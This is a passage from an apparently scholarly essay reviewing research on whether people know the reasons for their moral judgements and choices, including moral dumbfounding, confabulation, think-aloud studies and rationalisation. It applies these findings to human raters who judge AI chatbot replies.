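The best-known theory of this kind is the social intuitionist model, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt set out in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). It opposes the tradition of Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied children's moral development through the reasons they gave and assumed those reasons produced their judgements. Haidt argues that a moral judgement usually appears suddenly, as a feeling that something is right or wrong, with no awareness of the steps behind it. In his account, people reason later, when asked for a justification, and they do it like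 a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

People draw their arguments from what Haidt calls a priori moral theories, the acceptable reasons for praise and blame that a culture supplies. This extends Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain the causes of their behaviour to how they justify moral judgements. A person asked why an action was wrong looks for something that generally makes actions wrong, rather than for what produced the judgement.

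The model still gives reasoning some influence. One person's arguments can give another person new intuitions, and simply hearing that friends think something is wrong can change a person's mind. People can also change their own minds by imagining someone else's position, or occasionally by logic alone, though Haidt thinks logic alone rarely does this outside groups such as philosophers. He presents the whole model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

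The most famous evidence that people misreport why they judged comes from interviews by Haidt, Björklund and Murphy. They used a story in which Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together, decide to make love once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Asked whether this was all right, most people said at once that it was wrong and then looked for reasons. They mentioned inbreeding, until they remembered the contraception, and emotional harm, although the story ruled it out. Many ended by admitting that they could not give a reason, but were still sure that the act was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

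Haidt and Matthew Hersh found the same pattern when they interviewed liberals and conservatives about sexual morality. How much an act bothered people predicted their judgements well, but how harmful they thought it was did not. Haidt later noted that conservatives were more likely to be dumbfounded, but that the two groups differed much more over homosexuality than over consensual incest.

Dumbfounding shows that people can keep a judgement after giving up every reason they offered for it. This is good evidence that the judgement did not depend on those reasons by the end of the interview. It is weaker evidence that the reasons played no part in the first reaction, because the thought of inbreeding may have contributed to it even if the person later found other grounds, or none.

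A person who cannot defend a norm may still know what it is. Someone who says "it is wrong for a brother and sister to have sex" has stated a rule that fits their verdict on Julie and Mark and would probably predict their verdict on a similar story, but they cannot show that the rule is sound. The interviews are therefore better evidence about whether people's rules are sound than about whether people can say which rules their judgements follow.

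In another of Haidt's examples, the reason children give does not predict their judgements. Young children often say that an act is wrong because the person will be punished for it. But the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel had shown that they call hitting and hair-pulling wrong even when nobody is punished. Haidt suggests that the children have just heard this reason from adults.

### Three principles of harm

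To find out whether people can state the norms they follow, an experimenter first has to establish which norms those are. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this with pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In several of them a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them will kill one man:

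- Frank pushes the man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, again so that his body slows the boxcar.
- Jeff sees that the man is about to drop and does not pull the lever that would prevent it.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also happens to drop the man onto that track.

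Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Comparing Frank with Evan tests the contact principle, that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. Comparing Evan with Dennis tests the intention principle, that harm used as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Evan needs the boxcar to hit the man, whereas Dennis's plan would work even if the man were not there.

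Online volunteers judged 32 stories on a scale from "forbidden" through "permissible" to "obligatory". The stories included 18 matched pairs, six for each principle. The researchers analysed judgements from 332 people. Average verdicts differed in the predicted direction in every pair, and the difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18.

Cushman and colleagues then showed participants up to five pairs of stories on which the participants' own verdicts had followed a principle. Participants saw each pair side by side, with a reminder of which story they had judged more permissible, and explained why they had judged the two differently. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference that could account for the two verdicts, even if that was not the principle under test. Of the sufficient explanations, 95 per cent named the principle. The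 categories below overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What the 526 explanations contained | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difference that accounted for the verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| A difference that did not account for them | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| An admission of uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| A denial that the two cases differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
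| A claimed slip, or facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third could state the intention principle, although their verdicts had followed it. A quarter of the participants had studied some moral philosophy, where the intention principle is known as the doctrine of double effect. The intention principle had fairly small effects on verdicts in most of its pairs, so some people's verdicts may have matched it by chance, in which case they had no such reason to report. Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the effect in each pair, and the three principles still differed in how often people could state them.

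Some participants said that they must have clicked the wrong button, and others assumed that the man would survive, although the story said he would not. People offered such explanations after 9 per cent of the intention pairs, 9 per cent of the contact pairs and 5 per cent of the action pairs they had judged. A few may really have slipped, but random slips should be equally common for all three principles. The researchers concluded that people had confabulated some of these explanations because they could not otherwise account for their verdicts.

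These results complicate Compton's later claim that people can reliably tell concrete cases apart. The participants had both cases in front of them, and they succeeded in telling them apart far more often with some differences than with others. A knowledge engineer who asked them why Evan's act was worse than Dennis's would usually not have learned the rule that their verdicts followed.

The high figure for the action principle does not prove that people had used it consciously. They may have worked it out after giving their verdicts, by comparing the two stories on the screen and noticing that one man acted and the other did not. Cushman and colleagues accept this, and say that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. The experiment lacked the second group that Nisbett and Wilson's test requires, who would see the same two stories and somebody else's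 verdicts and try to explain them. If that group also named the action principle 81 per cent of the time, the participants' success would show only that the difference was easy to spot.

In the case of the contact principle, many people named physical contact as the difference and then rejected it as a reason. One participant thought that pulling the line had seemed more passive than pushing the man, but added that "that view is hard to justify now". This person may have accurately reported what caused the verdict, and judged it a bad reason. Anyone collecting norms from such people has to decide whether to record the rule their verdicts follow or the one they are prepared to defend.

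*A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), by the same team, found the same pattern of verdicts in a large set of judgements collected online. The judgements fitted the doctrine of double effect and varied little by gender, age or education.

The reason some norms are harder to state than others is less certain. Cushman and colleagues suggest that physical contact is more noticeable than the difference between a means and a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also shapes how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and that it affects moral judgement through those representations. A person might then feel that Evan did something worse without having weighed a moral rule about means. But Cushman and Young found the same for the distinction between acting and failing to act,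 which most people could state, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

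## The case that people often know why they judged

The four pairs of stockings were identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them. Much of the best-known evidence for confabulation comes from similar choices, where people cared little about the outcome or the experimenter had hidden what influenced them. Psychologists who put more trust in stated reasons accept most of these results, but argue that the experiments combined weak preferences with poor questions, and that people report their reasons much more accurately in a fair test.

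*People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confabulation to decisions that rest on weak internal variables, such as a faint preference. That could explain why people invent reasons in choice blindness experiments but report their reasons reasonably well in other experiments. The survey with reversed moral statements only partly fits this explanation, because people missed many reversals of even their strongest opinions.

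### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, assumed that people can report what they are attending to, and that short-term memory holds only a few such items at once, perhaps four. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head attends at various moments to the 7, the 3 they carry, the intermediate result 315 and the answer, 765. They can say each of these aloud as it comes up. Someone who adds 3 and 4 just remembers the answer, 7, so they have no steps to report.

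Thinking aloud means saying thoughts as they occur, either in the words already in mind or by putting an image into words. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this might slow people down a little but would not change how they did the task. Explaining, however, requires people to look for reasons and connections they would not otherwise have attended to, and this search can change the thinking that the researcher wants to observe.

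Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this prediction in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. So thinking aloud need not change how well people do a task, although this doesn't show that what they say is complete or true. The improvement from explaining suggests that raters who know they must justify a choice may choose differently from raters who only click.

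Ericsson and Simon found that what people said usually matched what they did. In one experiment, by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated a rule before sorting each card and followed it on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Following a rule one has just stated is easy, though, and Frankel and colleagues set a harder test. Their participants described afterwards how they had responded over runs of 30 trials, and the descriptions fitted more than 90 per cent of their responses.

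Accurate descriptions can still leave things out. A psychologist named Wilson (not Nisbett's co-author) had people write down the rule they were using to sort examples of a concept. A week later, the writers sorted the examples again from their notes, and strangers sorted them from the same notes. The writers' second sorts were closer to the strangers' sorts than to their own first ones. All the sorts agreed fairly well, so the notes were useful, but the writers had evidently left out something they knew at the time. Mildred Shaw's geologist, who was puzzled by her own rules after twelve weeks, may have had the same problem.

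Ericsson and Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly reviewed studies in which nobody should expect accurate reports. Some questions supplied so much background that people could answer without consulting their memory. Others came too late for an accurate report, or asked for information that people had never had in memory. For example, students who had read a passage from *Rabbit, Run* that described a messy crib had to say how the passage would have affected them without that description, but they had never read that version.

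Ericsson and Simon defended only reports of particular thoughts, preferably made while people were having them. They warned that for many activities people's reasons "may not be available directly or even at all". They also distrusted general questions about how someone does a task, because these encourage people to theorise. A knowledge engineer who asks a pathologist for a rule is asking this kind of question.

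### What a fair test requires

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, had already criticised Nisbett and Wilson's argument itself. They objected to its statistical tests and its definition of a cause. They also complained that it could not be disproved, because a false reason given by a participant counted as evidence for it and a true one could be dismissed as a lucky guess. Smith and Miller suspected that the argument served to protect attribution theory, a theory of how people explain behaviour. In some experiments people had behaved as that theory predicted, but their own reports had not supported it. Such a motive would not show that the argument was wrong.

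Nisbett and Wilson's argument can be tested by comparing people with observers, because it predicts that people will explain their own judgements no better than observers can. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite several studies from the 1980s in which people did better than observers. They also set out four requirements for a fair test of whether people are aware of an influence. The last column below applies these requirements to the stockings study.

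| Requirement | What it means | The stockings experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Embarrassment or a wish to please the experimenter should not affect the answers | Doubtful, since people may have denied an influence that sounded silly |
| Relevant | The questions should concern the information that people actually used | Newell and Shanks think it fails |
| Immediate | The questions should come during the judgement or as soon as possible afterwards | Largely met, since the interviewer asked on the spot |
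| Sensitive | People should have the same cues when they answer as when they judged | Probably met, since shoppers answered beside the display |

Newell and Shanks's objection about relevance, taken from Smith and Miller, depends on the difference between a direct cause and a remote one. Someone may order spinach because they believe it is healthy, and have forgotten that their mother told them so years ago. "It's healthy" is still a true account of the choice, even though it leaves out what their mother said.

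Position could have been a remote cause in the same way. The shoppers generally looked at the stockings from left to right. They may have compared each pair with the one before and switched to the new pair if it seemed no worse. Since the stockings were identical, they would then always have ended up with the last pair. They would have been comparing quality throughout, so they would have been right to give quality as their reason and to deny thinking about position. To show that the shoppers were unaware of how they chose, the interviewer needed to ask whether they had compared the pairs one after another, but didn't ask this.

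This explanation is plausible but untested, and it makes the shoppers' stated reason more honest but no more useful for predicting their choices. Someone who believed that the shoppers chose on quality would expect them to spread their choices evenly over identical pairs, and would predict less accurately than someone who knew about the effect of position. Similarly, an AI rater might prefer the second of two responses because coming second made it seem clearer. "It was clearer" may be a true report of what the rater thought, but a developer who relies on it will miss the effect of order.

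Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept their criticism of how researchers measure awareness, but say that they understate the evidence for unconscious influences. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research has not established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but worry that careless readers will conclude that unconscious influences don't exist.

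### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence that people know how they choose. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. The researchers varied these attributes from one choice to the next. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute and said whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as looking at only one attribute.

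The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Suppose that home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen. For a person who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, the values are

A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

B: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555

and this person should choose A. Someone with weights of 0.3 for size and 0.6 for the kitchen would value A at 0.39 and B at 0.69, and should choose B. A single choice is compatible with many sets of weights, but 100 choices rule most of them out. For people who seemed to be using shortcuts, the researchers fitted simpler formulas.

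The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. People reported their shortcuts less accurately. Between 35 and 47 per cent got the whole combination right, compared with about 17 per cent by guessing.

Morris and colleagues then ran a demanding version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid observers more for more accurate estimates of that participant's weights. The observers' estimates still correlated with the participants' weights at an average of only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The analysis covered 1,144 people in the United States, counting both choosers and observers.

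People may have been more accurate than the observers without noticing how they chose. Someone who already knows that they hate small homes can report giving size a large weight just from knowing that. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they cannot rule it out. Whether people noticed how they chose matters less to someone who only wants to know what a person values, since the person is a better source than an observer either way.

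These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, and the average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so a developer who wanted to hire only raters with good self-knowledge could not find them by asking.

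The task also made reporting easier than it usually is. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that few real choices come in a table of attributes, and that people may be less aware of an influence nobody has spelled out for them. The researchers gave participants nine possible causes to rate, whereas a rater comparing two AI responses has to identify the possible causes first. The studies also tested whether people knew their general policy over 100 choices. Someone could report that policy well and still be wrong about why they rejected one particular home.

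A follow-up by Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested influences that people are less likely to notice or admit. It put 727 people through tasks that induce 11 well-known biases. One was the halo effect, the tendency for a general impression to colour judgements of particular traits, as when students disliked a cold teacher's accent. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them had correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 with the actual effects. Many participants were almost perfectly accurate, but squaring these correlations shows that the reports accounted for only about 9 to 20 per cent of the variation. *Introspecting visual biases* (Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, 2026) reports that people could successfully introspect three classic visual biases, which most researchers had assumed was impossible.

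### Did people have reasons to condemn Julie and Mark?

Haidt's interviewers told people that Julie and Mark's night together had harmed nobody, and treated any mention of harm as a mistake. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked whether people believed this. Twenty-four students found it quite believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on a scale from 0 to 100), but much less believable that their relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

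In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students much as Haidt's team had done, and 21 disapproved of the act. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, none of the 21 changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one of their reasons. Fifteen agreed, at some point in the interview, with a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, most of them looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

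The interviewer pointed out this inconsistency to 17 students. All of them agreed that they should not have given up their reasons, and most said they had felt pressed to do so or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done. Some had even dropped objections unrelated to harm, such as that incest is against the rules. The students changed their justification because the question had changed, which fits Compton and Jansen's account.

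In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over six weeks. They looked for people who accepted that nobody was harmed and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone, since such people would have no reason to object. They found 14, of whom three disapproved of what the siblings did. After further checks, they put the rate of real dumbfounding at about zero.

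Royzman and colleagues make a good case that people had reasons available, but this doesn't show that they judged for those reasons. A student who condemned the siblings on instinct might doubt the happy ending because it conflicted with that verdict. The samples were small, and the standard for having a reason was generous. A student could meet it by believing that breaking a norm can be wrong without harming anyone. The students' remark that they had felt pressed was also an explanation they gave afterwards, when an interviewer asked for one.

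Other evidence about what caused the verdicts is conflicting. Haidt and Hersh's interviews suggested that people's feelings caused them, rather than perceived harm. But Royzman, Leeman and Baron found that perceived harm predicted condemnation of Julie and Mark, while people's general sensitivity to disgust did not. Haidt and Björklund (2008) report an experiment in which half the participants did a distracting attention task during the interview. They were dumbfounded more often than the others but reached the same verdicts. This suggests that finding reasons takes more effort than judging, as Haidt's theory predicts. It also fits Royzman's view, because a distracted person may have a reason but fail to put it into words.

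### When stated reasons are likely to be accurate

People describe their judgements most accurately when those judgements depended on few attributes. About half the participants who chose between homes had relied on a single attribute, and most of them could say which one. Without these participants, the average correlations fell slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82. Only 15 per cent of those who chose between films had relied on one attribute, which helps explain why their reports were less accurate.

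Questions about reasons should also come soon after the judgement. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people learned to predict which job candidates were suitable from their scores on several tests, some of them irrelevant. Participants rated the tests' relevance only at the end of each task, after 40 further predictions without feedback. They also did several tasks in which the tests had the same labels, A to F. Their ratings showed little explicit knowledge, and Evans and colleagues concluded that they had learned mostly without awareness. Lagnado and colleagues instead asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights the researchers estimated from the predictions, and giving the ratings did not change how accurately people predicted. Newell and Shanks take this as evidence that the late questions in the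 earlier experiment had made people look less aware than they were.

Lastly, people have to judge deliberately enough to remember something they can report. Morris and colleagues told their participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. Practice makes judgement less deliberate. In an experiment by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same simple way. They came to rely on the pattern without being able to report it, although they did notice more complicated patterns. Ericsson and Simon explain that as a task becomes automatic, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so people cannot report them. A trainee who works through a checklist may therefore explain a diagnosis more accurately than a specialist who recognises it at a glance.

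## The case that reasons made up afterwards are still useful

Some psychologists think that reasons made up afterwards are still useful, because other people can check them and use them to correct the judgement. For example, a specialist who recognises a disease at a glance may not be able to report how, but can still point to a swollen joint and a blood test that support the diagnosis. A colleague can check both against the patient's record, object that another disease would produce the same signs, and perhaps change the specialist's mind. The colleague can do this even if neither the joint nor the blood test led to the original diagnosis.

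### Reasoning as a way to persuade

People depend heavily on what others tell them, but some speakers lie and others are mistaken. Listeners protect themselves partly by deciding whom to trust. They may not trust an honest stranger, but the stranger can start from things they already believe and show that it would be inconsistent to accept those and reject the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for this exchange, in which speakers produce arguments and listeners evaluate them. They accept that people also sometimes correct their own mistakes when reasoning by themselves.

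Their theory separates an inference, the unconscious process that produces a belief, from an argument, which sets out premises and a conclusion. The steps of one need not match the steps of the other. For example, people believed that they existed long before they read Descartes, so "I think, therefore I am" does not describe how anyone came to that belief, but most people still find the argument convincing.

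If people reason to persuade others, speakers should look mainly for arguments on their own side, and they can start with weak ones because the listener's objections will show what needs improving. Listeners should be stricter, since a bad argument could mislead them.

An experiment by Koriat and colleagues supports the prediction about speakers. People answered questions such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and were too confident in their answers. Asking them for reasons against their answer made them much less overconfident, but asking for reasons in favour made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of some. A developer might therefore learn more by asking raters for the best case against their choice than by asking for the usual justification.

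Listeners who judge arguments strictly do not always judge them fairly. Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime, with almost identical methods and opposite conclusions. Each side rated the study whose conclusion it disliked as much more poorly conducted. Mercier and Sperber think that these readers were mostly producing arguments for their own side, although their task was to evaluate someone else's. Distrusting the speaker may affect people's judgements less than disliking the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they highly trusted or highly distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments.

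### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Researchers can't easily compare how people treat their own arguments with how they treat other people's, because the arguments differ. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, solved this with a version of the choice blindness trick. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems online. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and another participant's answer and argument, and could change their answer.

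For one problem, the reminder presented an answer participants had not chosen as their own, and presented their actual answer and argument as another participant's. People who had been wrong appeared to have given the right answer, and people who had been right appeared to have given the most common wrong one.

When the researchers explained the trick, 53 per cent of participants said they had noticed it, but only about a third of them could say which problem it involved. The researchers analysed the rest. In a second experiment, 174 new participants gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing their arguments.

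| Participants who did not notice the swap | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it defended a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it defended the right answer | 41% | 43% |

Writing the arguments did not help people find their mistakes. In the second experiment, 67 of the 86 people kept their intuitive answer after arguing for it. People were about as likely to abandon a right answer (24 per cent) as a wrong one (20 per cent). A few minutes later, when they thought the same arguments came from strangers, they rejected the bad ones much more often than the good ones.

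Participants were still rather poor judges. Across both experiments, 81 of the 194 arguments, or 42 per cent, defended right answers. Participants accepted 84 arguments, of which 47, or 56 per cent, defended right answers. Keeping only the accepted arguments would have improved the collection, but it would also have kept 37 arguments for wrong answers and discarded 34 for right ones.

The gap between how often people rejected good and bad arguments is better evidence than the rise in right answers. In the first experiment, the share of right answers rose from 41 to 62 per cent after people reviewed the arguments. But everyone who had been wrong received the right answer in the false reminder, so 59 per cent would have been right if everyone had kept the answer they were told they had given.

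Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the further doubt that excluding the people who noticed the trick may have left a group that was not paying much attention. Those who noticed tended to be better at the logic problems. Inattention could explain why people failed to recognise their own arguments, but not why they rejected the bad ones more often than the good ones.

Anyone who collects reasons should have a second person assess them, preferably someone who reached the opposite verdict. Participants thought they disagreed with the arguments they were reading, and Trouche and colleagues expect people to read an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. A supervisor who also prefers Response 2 is therefore a weak check on a rater's reason for preferring it. A rater who chose Response 1 would look harder, though the death penalty experiment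 suggests that this rater would also find faults that aren't there. If two raters disagree about whether a reply is too blunt, there may be no right answer to settle the dispute, as there would be for a logic problem.

### Learning from reasons one has invented

Mercier and Sperber's theory applies only when people give reasons to others. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people can also learn from reasons they invent for themselves. Cushman defines rationalisation as a process in which a person acts, makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adopts them. This looks like a mistake, because beliefs and desires are supposed to come before the choice.

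Making up reasons afterwards can be useful because people act on instinct, habit and social norms, as well as on good reasoning and errors. Natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped these instincts, habits and norms, so the behaviour they produce is often sensible even when nobody has thought it through. Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct, without knowing that many snakes are venomous. If she then decides that she recoiled because snakes are dangerous, she is wrong about the cause, because she had no such belief at the time. But the belief is true, and she can use it the next time she plans a walk.

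Cushman's example of a social norm is a Fijian taboo that forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of these foods are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but most mothers avoid them simply because of the taboo. A mother who explains her behaviour by deciding that the food is dangerous can work out further precautions, such as not giving it to her baby or to sick people.

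The woman who met the snake could instead have concluded that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain her recoil just as well. Cushman's answer is that people choose between explanations roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Suppose that either belief would make her 90 per cent likely to recoil, and that beforehand she gives a 10 per cent chance to the idea that snakes bite and a one-in-a-million chance to the crossbows. Her recoil multiplies both figures by 0.9, so biting remains 100,000 times as likely. Since the recoil does not help her choose between these two explanations, she chooses the one she already found more plausible.

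Nisbett and Wilson stressed how often people guess wrongly about what caused their own behaviour. Cushman stresses that someone can be wrong about why they avoided a snake and still be right that snakes are dangerous. But such guesses are only as good as the person's prior assumptions, so a rater drawn to a reply's length may well say they preferred it for its organisation, because that sounds like a better reason.

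*Rationalization is rational* appeared with published replies. Altay and Mercier (2020) agree that rationalisation is a biological adaptation, but say the available data do not show that it helps people reason or decide better. They think it protects people's reputations, and changes behaviour because other people hold us accountable. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. For instance, a parent who exaggerates the danger of a pond may watch a child more carefully, but anyone who recorded the parent's belief as a fact about ponds would be wrong.

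Other critics question the premises. In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford doubts how strong the evidence is that people rationalise. In *The rationale of rationalization* (2020), Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, broadly accept Cushman's description of rationalisation as a "useful fiction". But they find it unclear whether the fiction is the particular beliefs a person makes up or the whole idea that people have beliefs and desires.

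One of the experiments Cushman cites also shows how rationalisation can go wrong. Sharot and colleagues tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more, even though they had not chosen anything and so had no new information about which country would suit them. Cushman accepts that rationalisation sometimes fails and argues only that it is useful on average. The average benefit may be high for instincts about snakes, which natural selection has had a long time to shape, and much lower for reactions to chatbot replies.

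### The cost of asking

Asking for a reason can also change the judgement. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before they rated it, while the others wrote about their choice of university subject. The ratings of the students who analysed their reasons had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other group.

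In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses, and the researchers compared their choices with the ratings of supposed experts, students who had taken the courses. Students who analysed their reasons again agreed less with the experts, as did students who rated every attribute of every course. Rating the attributes apparently made the courses seem more alike.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, explain that people who look for reasons find ones that are plausible and easy to put into words. Someone who likes a painting by Monet may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. They may then decide, at least for a while, that they don't much like the painting.

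In the same article, Wilson and colleagues concede that experts are a questionable standard for taste, since nobody is harmed if a student prefers a jam that experts dislike, so they also looked at whether people were happy with their own choices. They asked 43 women to rate five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, and then let them take one home. Of the 21 women who had written about unrelated matters, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had explained what they liked and disliked about each poster.

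When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons had faded by then and the women's original tastes had returned. This may not fully explain the result, because women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied, on average, than the other women who took one. The groups were too small to settle the matter.

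Mercier and Sperber interpret such results differently, suggesting that when people have only a weak preference, reasoning pushes them towards whatever is easiest to defend. In an experiment by Simonson, people chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. More of them picked the better beer when they were also offered a third, which cost even more but was no better. The third beer made the second easy to defend as equally good and cheaper. Having to justify the choice strengthened the effect, and people who chose this way departed further from preferences they had stated beforehand.

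The jam study doesn't establish that too much thinking is bad, although it has become famous as proof of that. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, points out that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten or confused some of the tastes. In an early version, five people explained their reaction to each jam immediately after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts', though five people are too few to show much. The students' reasons also agreed closely with their own ratings, perhaps because they wanted to look consistent, or because they correctly reported the basis of a new opinion that the request for reasons had helped to create.

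The evidence is weak for a more ambitious claim, that people decide better after a distraction than after conscious thought. In an early study, 60 per cent of people who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of four cars, compared with 25 per cent of those who deliberated. Many researchers then failed to repeat the result, and an experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction.

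The narrower finding about reasons has more support. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the harm from giving reasons depends on the kind of task, and Mercier and Sperber cite this as another study in which giving reasons moved people away from expert ratings. But in the meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, people who explained their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. Explaining may help with problems people can solve step by step and hurt when the answer depends on taste. Judging a chatbot's reply can involve both, as when a rater must check a calculation and decide whether the tone is condescending.

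Knowledge also seems to keep people's attitudes stable when they analyse their reasons. In an earlier study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after doing this, but knowledgeable people did not, because their reasons agreed with what they already felt. Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) likewise describes experts' intuitions and explicit reasons as "in sync". This agreement makes experts' judgements more stable when someone asks about them, but an expert's reasons could agree with a judgement without having caused it.

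### Good reasons that make bad rules

These arguments most strongly support the claim that a reason made up afterwards can still be sound. If a rater says that a reply gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, a pharmacist can check the dose regardless of whether the rater noticed it before or after choosing the other reply.

It is harder to defend the claim that reasons made up afterwards help predict what people will do. Mercier and Sperber review studies in which attitudes people stated after giving reasons predicted their later behaviour much less well than attitudes stated without reasons, and often not at all. These studies tested the attitudes, not whether the reasons would have worked as rules. Still, if an opinion fades within weeks, the reasons that produced it are unlikely to be a good guide to what the person will prefer next month.

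Reasons might predict later judgements better when people are held accountable for them. If Altay and Mercier are right that people act on their rationalisations because others expect them to, a judge who has published a reason has an incentive to follow it in the next case, while a rater whose explanation is only stored in a dataset does not.

Even a sound reason can imply different verdicts from the judgements it was meant to explain. The Fijian taboo also covers some closely related seafoods that are harmless. Suppose a mother explains the taboo by saying that the food is dangerous to babies, and a researcher records the rule "do not eat what is dangerous to babies". That rule permits the harmless seafoods and forbids dangerous foods that the taboo does not cover. It is a better basis for dietary advice than the taboo, but it is the wrong record of the community's norms, and a review of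 the argument would not reveal the error because the argument is sound.

The same could happen with the explainer case. A second rater might agree that a clear outline helps when a user wants a topic explained in depth, and so approve the instruction to provide one. Compton and Jansen claim that justifications are adequate in context, which suggests that reviewers who look at the same case will often find little to object to. Neither rater is likely to think of the user who only wants the boiling point of ethanol, so someone has to show them that request and ask which reply they prefer. If they choose the bare figure, they can limit the instruction to requests for explanations.

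## Whether doctors, judges and philosophers know their own reasons

Most people in these experiments were students, passers-by or online volunteers, judging things outside their work. Experts might know their reasons better, because they have judged similar cases for years and often have to explain themselves to patients, courts or colleagues. Or they might know them less well, because practice makes judgement automatic and, as Ericsson and Simon argued, leaves fewer steps to report.

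### How judgement analysis works

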